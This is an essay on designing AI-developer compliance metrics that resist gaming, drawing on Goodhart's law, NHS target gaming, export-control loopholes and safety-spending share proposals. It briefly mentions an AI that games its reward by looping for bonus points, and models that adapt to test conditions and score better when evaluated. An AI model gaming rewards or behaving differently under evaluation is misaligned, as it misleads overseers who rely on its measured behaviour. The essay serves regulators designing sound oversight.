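# Designing compliance metrics for AI developers that cannot be met without the substance

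## What a compliance metric is and how it separates from its purpose

A compliance metric is a measurable quantity that a regulator uses to decide whether a rule applies to a company or whether the company has met its obligation under the rule. Laws and proposals for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use several, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, the share of a budget spent on safety work, and a model's score on a test. Compliance metrics are much older than AI, and companies have long been able to reach the required number, in many cases, without doing what the number is meant to represent.

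Suppose a law requires every large AI developer to spend 10 per cent of its research budget on safety. (The figures here are invented.) Two companies have research budgets of $1 billion each, and last year each spent $40 million on safety. The first moves $60 million out of product research, hires people to look for dangerous abilities in its models, and builds better defences against theft. The second hires nobody, and its accountants reclassify $60 million of existing work on spam filtering and server reliability that could loosely be called safety. Both companies report $100 million in safety spending, which meets the legal requirement.

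The obligation is what lawmakers want the rule to achieve, in this case a lower risk of serious harm. They can't measure that risk directly, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that usually accompanies the result they want. Safety spending is a proxy, and it becomes a compliance metric once the law attaches consequences to it. Gaming means improving the metric without equally improving what it represents. The second company games the metric by relabelling, which means moving existing activity into a category that counts without changing the activity, and it may not have broken any law.

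Other gaming is plainly illegal. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts an analogous case from the car industry, in which Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over. Whether or not the gaming is legal, the result is cosmetic compliance, where the company meets the letter of the requirement with little or none of its substance.

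### Three jobs for a number

A number used to determine who falls under a rule is a trigger. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI (since revoked), used one. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the order imposed reporting duties on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a trigger catches a harmless developer, that developer files unnecessary reports, which is a small burden as long as the duties are light. If it misses a dangerous one, that developer escapes every duty in the rule, and the regulator may not even learn that the developer exists. It is therefore acceptable for a trigger to catch too many developers, until the duties it imposes become burdensome.

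The spending share, by contrast, decides whether a company already under the rule has complied. A wrong pass gives the company an official finding in its favour, which it can show to a court or a customer, and the regulator will struggle to reopen the matter. A wrong failure penalises a company that may be doing good work by other means, and every other company learns to focus on the spending share.

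Numbers can also inform the public, as a published test score does. Nobody is fined for an error, readers can compare the score with other evidence, and the publisher can correct it the next year. There is still pressure on the score if sales or reputations depend on it. Public test questions leaked into language models' training data, and Issues in Science and Technology notes that leaderboard gains then became harder to interpret. But the pressure is usually weaker than when a licence or a fine is at stake, so a number that is reliable as public information may become unreliable as a compliance metric.

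### Why regulators use numbers anyway

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares two instructions to a police officer. The first tells her to ticket those, and only those, who drive faster than 55 miles per hour. She measures speeds but does not decide which speeds are unlawful or which drivers to excuse. The second tells her to "ensure safe driving", which leaves nearly everything to her judgment. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* shortens the two instructions to "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". The speed limit rules out plenty of safe driving and allows some unsafe driving, but an officer can check it easily with a radar gun, drivers know in advance what is required, and there is little to dispute. A budget share has similar advantages for an AI regulator, who can check it with an audit. To find out whether a company "takes adequate care", the regulator would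 need experts, months of work and probably lawyers.

Neither kind of rule fits its purpose exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that it doesn't need to cover to serve its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that it should cover. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. The 10 per cent rule is over-inclusive towards a developer of weather-forecasting models that spends 3 per cent on safety and has no need to spend more. It is under-inclusive towards the company that meets the threshold through inventive accounting.

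People usually defend tolerating such misfits on grounds of predictability, an argument Schauer thinks is often overstated. A better argument is that although following a rule faithfully will produce some unjust or silly results, officials who are free to depart from it will also make mistakes. One should therefore compare how often each approach leads to errors and how much harm those errors do. Schauer does not assume that following the rule is always better.

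The comparison has an extra difficulty for AI developers. A driver doing 70 cannot make the radar gun read 50, but a company can do something very similar by changing what it counts in a spending category. The rule's errors then grow as companies learn how it works.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of this problem came out of British monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to show that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for replacing its direct limits on bank lending with control through interest rates. It made the change in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*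 that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart called this a "jocular footnote", and the 1997 restatement drops the cautious "tend to". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader than either.

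Retellings of the episode tend to omit two details. First, Goodhart observed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. In Britain, the relation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main indicator, held up well. Second, Goodhart does not mainly blame cheating. The reform itself encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more attractive rates, which changed what the money figures meant. There was also some gaming-like behaviour, since well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out loans just to deposit the money again.

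The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied the evaluation of public programmes, put much more emphasis on corruption in his version. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him as writing that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". So Campbell expected the number to stop being informative and the activity behind it to get worse. Where superiors judged police departments by the proportion of crimes they solved, some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them, and some burglars earned lighter sentences by confessing to other people's burglaries. Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. In AI, the equivalent damage to the activity itself would be a safety team dropping useful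 work because it falls outside the category that counts.

### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are usually grouped together as Goodhart's law. They start with a regulator who has a true goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and accepts every case in which M reaches some threshold.

In the regressional kind, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects for lucky noise as well as a high G. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the best estimate of G is half of M. A model that scores ten points above average is then probably about five points above average in G. A regulator who licenses the models with the highest scores on a safety test will therefore license some that scored well only because they drew easy questions. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that only a perfect metric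 avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team picked on height alone, but rates it the easiest kind to correct, because one can estimate the noise and discount the score accordingly.

The severity of the problem depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the error follows a bell curve. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous successes. The correlation between M and G then turns negative among the top values of M, so a higher score there predicts a worse result on the goal. The model is very basic, but it gives a reason to worry about a loosely defined spending category, where most companies misstate a little and one or two could misstate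 almost without limit.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes cases outside the range in which anyone observed the relation between the metric and its purpose. Suppose a regulator notices that, among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more dangerous requests come from more careful developers. If the regulator then demands near-total refusal, developers could produce models that refuse almost everything, and the refusal rate would no longer indicate care. *Embedded Agency* points out that this is harder to foresee than regressional error, because behaviour changes sharply at a scale where nobody has data.

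In the causal kind, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and its purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, an AI regulator might find that developers with big safety teams have fewer accidents and make big teams compulsory, when both the teams and the good record came from cautious management, which a headcount rule can't create. Goodhart's money figures seem to fall largely into this category.

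Finally, in the adversarial kind, someone with different goals causes the collapse, as when our second company relabels its spam filtering. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that works through incentives a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their model, the company finds another cause of the metric, one that stayed constant while the regulator was studying the data, and changes it. For the spending rule, that cause is the boundary of the accounting category, which had stayed constant only because nobody yet had a reason to move it.

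The paper is a taxonomy with toy models and has no data on how often each mechanism occurs. It is still useful to a drafter because the mechanisms need different remedies. Discounting a score for luck does not prevent relabelling, and even good auditors will not fix a headcount rule based on a misunderstanding of why some companies have fewer accidents.

### Governance misspecification

Sometimes the proxy is a word in a statute. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines "governance misspecification" as any case in which a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The idea comes from AI research, where "misspecification" means that a system's behaviour departs from what its designers wanted. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course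 quickly. The program scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

One of the paper's legal examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union had a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down on a target before they completed a circuit. An object is not "in orbit" until it has completed at least one circuit, so the system did not violate the treaty, though it could strike from space and evade American early-warning radar. The Americans extended their radar coverage, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to an express ban on "fractional orbital missiles".

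The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a different way. Congress let American consumers copy music at home, on condition that the price of digital copying equipment included a royalty. It expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, and defined the devices in great detail. The definition left out recordings on any object that also held computer programs, and so excluded hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player, took its files from a computer's hard drive. The record industry sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not apply. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could now avoid it by passing the music through a computer.

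According to the paper, the treaty case is gaming because the Soviet Union exploited the wording. The recording case mainly resulted from changing technology. Music moved to computers for reasons unrelated to royalties, and only afterwards could people use the gap to avoid the rule. A rough test for distinguishing the two is whether the failure would have happened even if nobody had read the rule.

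The court's refusal to stretch the Act fits Schauer's cautious observation that admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of power than using the same sign to exclude a bear. American courts did eventually narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which, read literally, made it a crime to break a website's terms of service, but they would not widen the recording statute. Two statutes prove little, but a drafter should probably expect less help from judges when a rule covers too little than when it covers too much. A rule that covers too much can still fail. Nevada had to repeal its 2011 law on driverless cars because the definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance.

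Both causes of failure have already appeared in controls on computing hardware. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines kept getting faster, and the government repeatedly raised the limit, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer served its purpose, even without anyone gaming it.

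The A800 and H800 chips, by contrast, existed because of a rule. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading products to comply and sold the new versions there. A year later, in October 2023, the department announced a ban on those too. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limit again, she would restrict it "the very next day".

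## Finding the cheapest way to comply before a metric is adopted

When the Commerce Department published its limits on chip exports, the task for Nvidia's engineers was to design the most useful chip that still fell within them. Before a rule takes effect, a drafter can do a similar exercise by taking the company's side and looking for the cheapest way to meet the metric. If that way also achieves most of the rule's purpose, the metric is probably worth trying. If it achieves very little, the drafter finds out after a few weeks of work instead of years of failed enforcement.

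The rule has to work on companies that look for the cheapest way to comply, even though some never will. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of how people respond to a scoring rule they know, supports this approach. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes the field's most significant result as the finding that someone facing a single test takes the least costly action that lets them pass, so they game the test if that costs less than improving.

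The test has five steps.

1. Write the obligation in one sentence that doesn't mention the metric. "Outsiders cannot steal the developer's most dangerous models" will do. "The developer invests adequately in safety" won't, because it assumes that spending is the answer. This step is harder than it looks when the drafters disagree about what they want. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that a metric chosen to paper over conflicting goals may track none of them, and thinks using one is often worse than doing nothing.
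2. List everything that raises the metric, including things no respectable company would admit to. Accountants and engineers will think of more of these than lawyers will. It also helps to ask who is able to alter the data.
3. Price each route. The drafter needs the cost per unit of the metric, counting staff time, legal advice, lost sales and any expected penalty, and also the most that the route can supply. Rough figures are fine, since the routes often differ in cost by a factor of ten.
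4. Find the cheapest mix that passes. Where each route has a steady price, this means using up the cheapest one first and then moving to the next.
5. Ask how much of the obligation that mix delivers, and how much of it the company would have delivered with no rule at all.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a rule awards points for safety work and requires each developer to earn 100 points a year. Real safety work costs $1 million a point. Relabelling loosely related work as safety work costs $0.1 million a point, but the developer has only enough of it to earn 80 points. It relabels all of it for $8 million and earns the other 20 points with real safety work for $20 million. Compliance costs $28 million and delivers 20 points' worth of real safety work. If the developer was already doing that much, the rule has added only paperwork.

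The legislature could raise the target to 120, or keep the current target and pay for checks that limit relabelling to 30 points.

| Rule | Relabelled points | Real points | Cost if the developer games | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 100 | 80 | 20 | $28 million | $100 million |
| Target of 120 | 80 | 40 | $48 million | $120 million |
| Target of 100, relabelling capped at 30 | 30 | 70 | $73 million | $100 million |

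The higher target adds 20 real points and the checks add 50. A target of 150 would also produce 70 real points, but it would cost an honest developer $150 million. Under any of the uncapped targets, a developer that games the metric saves $72 million compared with an honest rival. The checks cut that saving to $27 million. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of English health-service targets, describes a "Gresham's law" of gaming, in which honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game as well. A rule that leaves the $72 million saving in place gives honest developers the same reason to start gaming.

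The 80 is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows how much a company could relabel until it has a reason to try. If the true figure is 120, the higher target produces no real points, while the capped rule still produces 70 as long as the checks hold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where the general pattern of behaviour depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of manipulation and improvement, and moving the threshold only changes which agents behave in which way. In every version of the model, agents just short of the threshold prefer manipulation, even though it might fail.

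Raising the target every year based on last year's results also gives people a reason to hold back. Soviet planners set targets this way, and managers learned to limit their output. Bevan and Hood quote the saying that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

The example so far covers a single year, but the benefits of real safety work may last longer, and Huang and colleagues work out how much difference this makes. Let c⁺ be the cost of a unit of real improvement and c⁻ the cost of a unit of gaming. Let γ be the fraction of an improvement that survives to the next period, and β the weight the company gives to the next period compared with this one. The effective cost of real improvement is then (1 − βγ)c⁺, and if this exceeds c⁻, the company never improves, whatever thresholds the regulator sets. With β and γ both at 0.9, a point of real improvement in our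 example effectively costs $0.19 million, which is still more than relabelling. With β at 0.95 and γ at 0.97, it costs about $0.08 million, and a well-designed series of tests could then make real improvement the better choice.

I would not rely on this too heavily for AI, though, because in the model the company must pay for its gaming again in every period.

A reclassified budget line tends to stay reclassified, so relabelling also takes less work over time. A safeguard built for one model may be of little use on its successor, which makes γ low.

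### Why a stronger incentive can make matters worse

In the example, relabelling wastes a little money but does no other harm. A metric can also draw effort away from useful work that it doesn't count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem, in which one party (the principal) wants another (the agent) to do several tasks but can measure only some of them.

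Their leading case is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills, t₁, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, t₂, which it doesn't. Her pay is a fixed sum plus α₁ for each point of measured performance, so α₁ is the strength of the incentive. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each task. C is the personal cost of her effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast the cost of extra effort on each task rises as she does more of it, and C₁₂ how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. Finally, r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random noise in the scores. The best strength for the incentive is

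α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator determines whether there should be a bonus at all, while the denominator only shrinks the bonus when scores are noisy. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1, an hour on higher-order thinking is worth 3, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on higher-order thinking. The first extra hour on basic skills then adds 1 but displaces work worth 1.5. The school would do better with no bonus, and doubling the bonus would roughly double the damage.

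C₁₂ can also be negative, which strengthens the case for the bonus. This would happen if drilling basic skills made higher-order thinking easier to teach. A rule requiring developers to log every security incident might work the same way, since the log would help staff with problems that nobody measures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result, about a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor can divide a fixed amount of attention freely between speed and care, and he will do some work even for a flat fee. Any bonus for speed then draws all his attention away from care, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

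How far this applies to AI depends largely on what safety work developers would do without a metric. The contractor works carefully for a flat fee but stops doing so when offered the bonus. A developer that does no unmeasured safety work has none to lose, and a narrow metric might get it to do some. The danger is greatest for the most careful companies, which are also the most likely to take the metric seriously.

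A more accurate measurement does not necessarily solve the problem. Baker (1992) shows in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when pay depends on something other than the principal's real objective, the agent's incentives generally fall short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that the agent in Baker's model puts effort into the wrong situations. For example, a developer that earns credit for each hour of adversarial testing could log the hours accurately but spend them on old models that are easy to test.

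A cleverer formula is unlikely to help either. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) proves that, in its model, if any reasonable scoring rule can draw out the desired kind of effort, a simple weighted sum of the measured features can too. The drafter's time is better spent choosing what to measure. Employers seem to distrust formulas for complicated work. Prendergast's (1999) review of the research on incentives notes the prediction that complex jobs will typically lack explicit performance contracts.

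### What happened in English hospitals and ambulance services

Regulators have never applied a metric of this kind to AI developers for long enough to produce good data, but there is plenty of data from an analogous case, the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation, or "trust", an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets and indicators, with a few "key targets" counting most. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

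Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using A&E. By March 2003 almost nobody on England's waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited over a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of those on the lists, respectively, had waited that long.

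*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares ambulance performance in England and Wales. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In England, 3 of 32 trusts met this target in 2000–01, before star ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same target but did not tie it to a public ranking. The Welsh service missed it, and the government lowered the target to 65 and then 60 per cent. England had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one trust reached 75 per cent of them in that time at both the start and the end of the period. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although performance on the unmeasured work mostly stayed the same instead of collapsing.

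Some of the improvement was fictitious. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted the response times and found that in some trusts the number of calls jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after. Staff had changed the recorded times of late arrivals to meet the target. To test for this, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls answered between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict the number in the next minute, and compared that with the recorded number. They found altered times in about a third of trusts. One trust had an innocent spike at every whole minute because its staff rounded the times by hand.

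The inspectors estimated that corrections to recorded response times added at most 6 per cent to a trust's performance, compared with gains of up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial real improvement, and the response times seem to support this. But the 6 per cent covers only altered times. Trusts also decided which emergency calls were category A, and the proportion ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from how trusts classified calls.

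A&E figures have a similar gap. Official statistics for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. That was up from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients did notice some improvement. Bevan and Hood, who are more sceptical than Bevan and Hamblin, accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say that without systematic audits one can't tell how much of the improvement was genuine or how far losses elsewhere offset it.

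### Gaming routes and the traces they leave

The hospitals and ambulance services found, between them, most of the ways to game a metric that a drafter should look for in the second step of the test.

Relabelling was the simplest method. Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some met the target by moving trolleys into hallways and reclassifying them as beds. When a developer relabels spending, the amount in the category that counts towards the metric jumps in the first reporting year, neighbouring categories shrink by about as much, and total spending and staff numbers barely change. To detect this, a regulator needs figures for the neighbouring categories and for years before anyone knew about the rule.

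If the metric is a ratio, a company can also change the denominator. Suppose an ambulance service reaches 70 out of 100 category A calls in time. If its control room downgrades ten of the late ones, it has reached 70 out of 90, or 78 per cent, and passes without responding any faster. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once. A 2006 audit later reported that some ambulance services had reclassified calls after the event. A developer could do the same by moving product research out of the research budget, which raises the safety share of what remains. Because the ratio improves while the numerator stays the same, a rule should require companies to report both numbers.

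Splitting a project is mainly a way to avoid triggering duties. A developer might divide a training project between two affiliates so that neither reaches the threshold size. A cluster of projects just below the threshold with the same owners, staff or hardware is a sign of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against a related mistake. Auditors can assess one component of a company and treat the result as a verdict on the whole. They want audits to cover the organisation, including models it uses internally and never releases.

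Organizations can also meet a metric by manipulating timing. The British Medical Association reported, based on surveys, that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A developer could similarly put its best staff on safety for the month of the audit. Results would then look better during the audit than before and after it, but this would be visible only if someone also collected results outside the audit month.

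Neglecting unmeasured work is the most dangerous way to meet a metric, because the metric itself may look excellent. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The evidence came from clinical incident forms, a separate record that covered all patients. For a developer that has to meet a target for testing new models, the equivalent check is whether its monitoring of old models has got worse.

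A developer can also prepare only for the test, as Volkswagen did. Issues in Science and Technology lists warning signs of this in AI: scores rise abruptly to the ceiling, the differences between leading systems shrink, test questions turn up in training data, and improvements on the test stop matching results in actual use. The article adds that a model may adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to, so this can happen even when the company has no bad intent. The last sign is probably the most informative, but it can only be seen by monitoring models after release, and the article cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found such monitoring underdeveloped.

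The ambulance services were easier to police in one respect, because they answered enough calls for a spike at eight minutes to stand out. An AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, too few for any pattern to be convincing, so regulators will have to depend more on documents, visits and people willing to talk. Such sources mattered in the NHS too, where inspectors first came across the corrected times while visiting a service, and whistle-blowers prompted the 2006 audit. Even after the inspectors named the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, its control room was still altering times up to three years later.

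### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

If the cheapest way to comply achieves too little, the drafter can add checks, as in the worked example, or measure something else. There are broadly four kinds of thing to measure. Inputs are the resources a company puts in, such as money or staff. Processes are the steps it takes, such as testing a model before release. Outputs are what those steps produce, for example a model that resists a certain share of attacks. Outcomes are the effects on the world, here harm or its absence.

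Inputs are the easiest to audit and usually the easiest to game, though this depends on the input. A developer can easily relabel other work as "safety research" because the two often look similar. It is much harder to pass something else off as a defibrillator, so an auditor can check whether an ambulance carries one. A drafter who has to use an input should look for one that is hard to confuse with anything else.

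The easiest way to comply with a process rule is usually to produce the paperwork. A company can hold every required meeting and ignore whatever comes up. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise", and that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Process rules still have the advantage of applying before anything goes wrong.

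Outputs are closer to the goal, but the link between the two may still be weak. The government justified the eight-minute target by saying that it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who had heart attacks. This claim drew on a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that ambulances had reached within 14 minutes. Six per cent of the patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 per cent. The benefit is real but modest, and patients get none of it if ambulances record faster times without arriving sooner. The target also distorted what counted as success. Inspectors reported a common view that a crew had failed if it arrived just after eight minutes, even if it saved the patient.

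Outcomes are usually the best thing to measure when they are available. A company can find its own way to reduce harm, and often the cheapest way to report fewer deaths is to have fewer. But outcome measures can also be gamed. New York State began publishing death rates for heart surgery in 1989, and the rates fell dramatically, but researchers found that such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult cases. Bevan and Hamblin suggest combining different types of measure. For ambulances, they would record whether vehicles carry defibrillators, how fast they arrive, and how often the patient's heart starts beating again. If arrival times improve but patients' hearts are not restarted more often, someone should check the arrival times.

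That last figure is missing for catastrophic risks from AI. Even in surgery, where about 2 per cent of patients die, a single extra death can greatly change a surgeon's results for the year, and catastrophes are far rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent for the careful developer and 60 per cent for the careless one. Ten such years are therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk is below 1 per cent, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the technology unchanged throughout. A catastrophe would tell the regulator more about the developer, but only after the harm had occurred.

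Near misses are more frequent, but regulators mostly learn of them from the company, so counting them can reward companies for reporting fewer. St George's, a hospital trust in London, twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations before the government had withdrawn its status as a transplant centre. A metric based on reported failures would have ranked it below a hospital that kept quiet about its failures. A drafter can require developers to report near misses, and have inspectors check whether they do, without scoring anyone on the number reported.

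## Requiring a minimum share of spending or compute for safety

Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to score developers on them, so people who want a number for safety usually measure an input, such as spending or compute. California may soon consider a requirement of this kind. In the autumn of 2026, Democratic state senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, it would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification.

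The public-radio report doesn't specify a percentage or define safety research, and most of the bill's effect will depend on those two things. According to the headline, Becker is about to introduce the bill, but according to the text, he already has. The headline is probably right. The *2026 Legislative Calendar* from CPhA, the state's pharmacists' association, lists 20 February as the last day to introduce bills in the 2026 session, which ended on 30 November. Micheli (2024), in *CA Legislative Explainer*, quotes the constitutional rule that a new session convenes on the first Monday in December of each even-numbered year, which this year is 7 December. Without a special session, Becker can't formally introduce the bill before then.

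At a hearing in late October, the committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills once legislators return, as Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. The hearing concerned Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework (their plan for assessing and limiting severe risks) and report safety problems to the state. That law lets each developer decide how much to spend on safety, whereas a share rule would set a minimum.

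### One third, then 20 per cent

The best-known version of the idea dates from October 2023, when a group of prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman, called on companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) funding into safety and ethical use (VOA, *Governments, Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Top Researchers Say*). Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, presents the one-third share as a priority and does not derive it from an estimate of how much work the risks require. A later version in the journal Science estimated that safety made up 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, so on almost any reading the group was asking for a very large increase.

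Unlike someone making an appeal, a legislature would have to explain why the figure is a third rather than 10 or 50 per cent. It would also have to say what "ethical use" covers, since a company could meet much of the requirement with existing work on privacy and customer complaints.

OpenAI had made a narrower promise that July. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that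 the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

The evidence comes from anonymous sources, though it fits what Leike said under his own name. But the commitment would have been weak even if OpenAI had kept it, because "secured to date" meant a share of only the compute the company had secured by July 2023, when it was about to acquire far more chips. Suppose its computing power doubled every year. A team that kept a fifth of the 2023 stock would have had 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four.

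### What the share is a share of

Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and gives examples of the work counted as safety: alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and evaluation.

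For the same week and under the same definition of safety, the company could therefore honestly report two figures, one twice the other, depending on the denominator. A developer facing a 10 per cent rule would fail on the first figure and pass on the second, and a statute that specified only "AI research" as the denominator would let the developer choose which figure to report.

A developer can raise its reported safety share by changing what it counts, without reallocating any chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job it runs on its chips and publish how it divides the total. In their invented example, 64 per cent of computing power goes to research on making models more capable, 4 per cent to other research, 4 per cent to filters that watch for misuse, and 21 per cent to serving customers (including 2 per cent whose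 results feed back into training), while 7 per cent sits idle. If the other research is the safety work, the company's safety share is 4 per cent of all its computing power, or 5.9 per cent (4 out of 68) of the computing power it uses for research. If the company also counts the misuse filters as safety research, its share of research rises to 11 per cent (8 out of 72).

The numerator is the more rewarding place to cheat. Let S be counted safety spending and B the research budget, so that the share is s = S/B. Relabelling one dollar of other research as safety raises the share by 1/B. Moving one dollar of other research out of the budget altogether raises it by only about s/B. At a share of 20 per cent, relabelling is therefore five times as effective. But the denominator contains much bigger items, and auditors may be watching it less closely. A developer with $1.8 billion of safety work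 in a $10 billion budget has a share of 18 per cent. It can reach 20 per cent by relabelling $200 million, or by deciding that a single $1 billion training run was product development and not research. (These figures are invented too.)

A rule based on computing power must also specify whose chips count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that what a developer uses for research and for running its models differs from what it owns, since some developers mostly rent from cloud companies. A rule that covered only owned chips would miss most of the work at such a developer. Even if the rule included rented chips, it could miss training that a partner performs on the developer's behalf. Dean and Larsen list outside computing power among the loopholes that worry them most.

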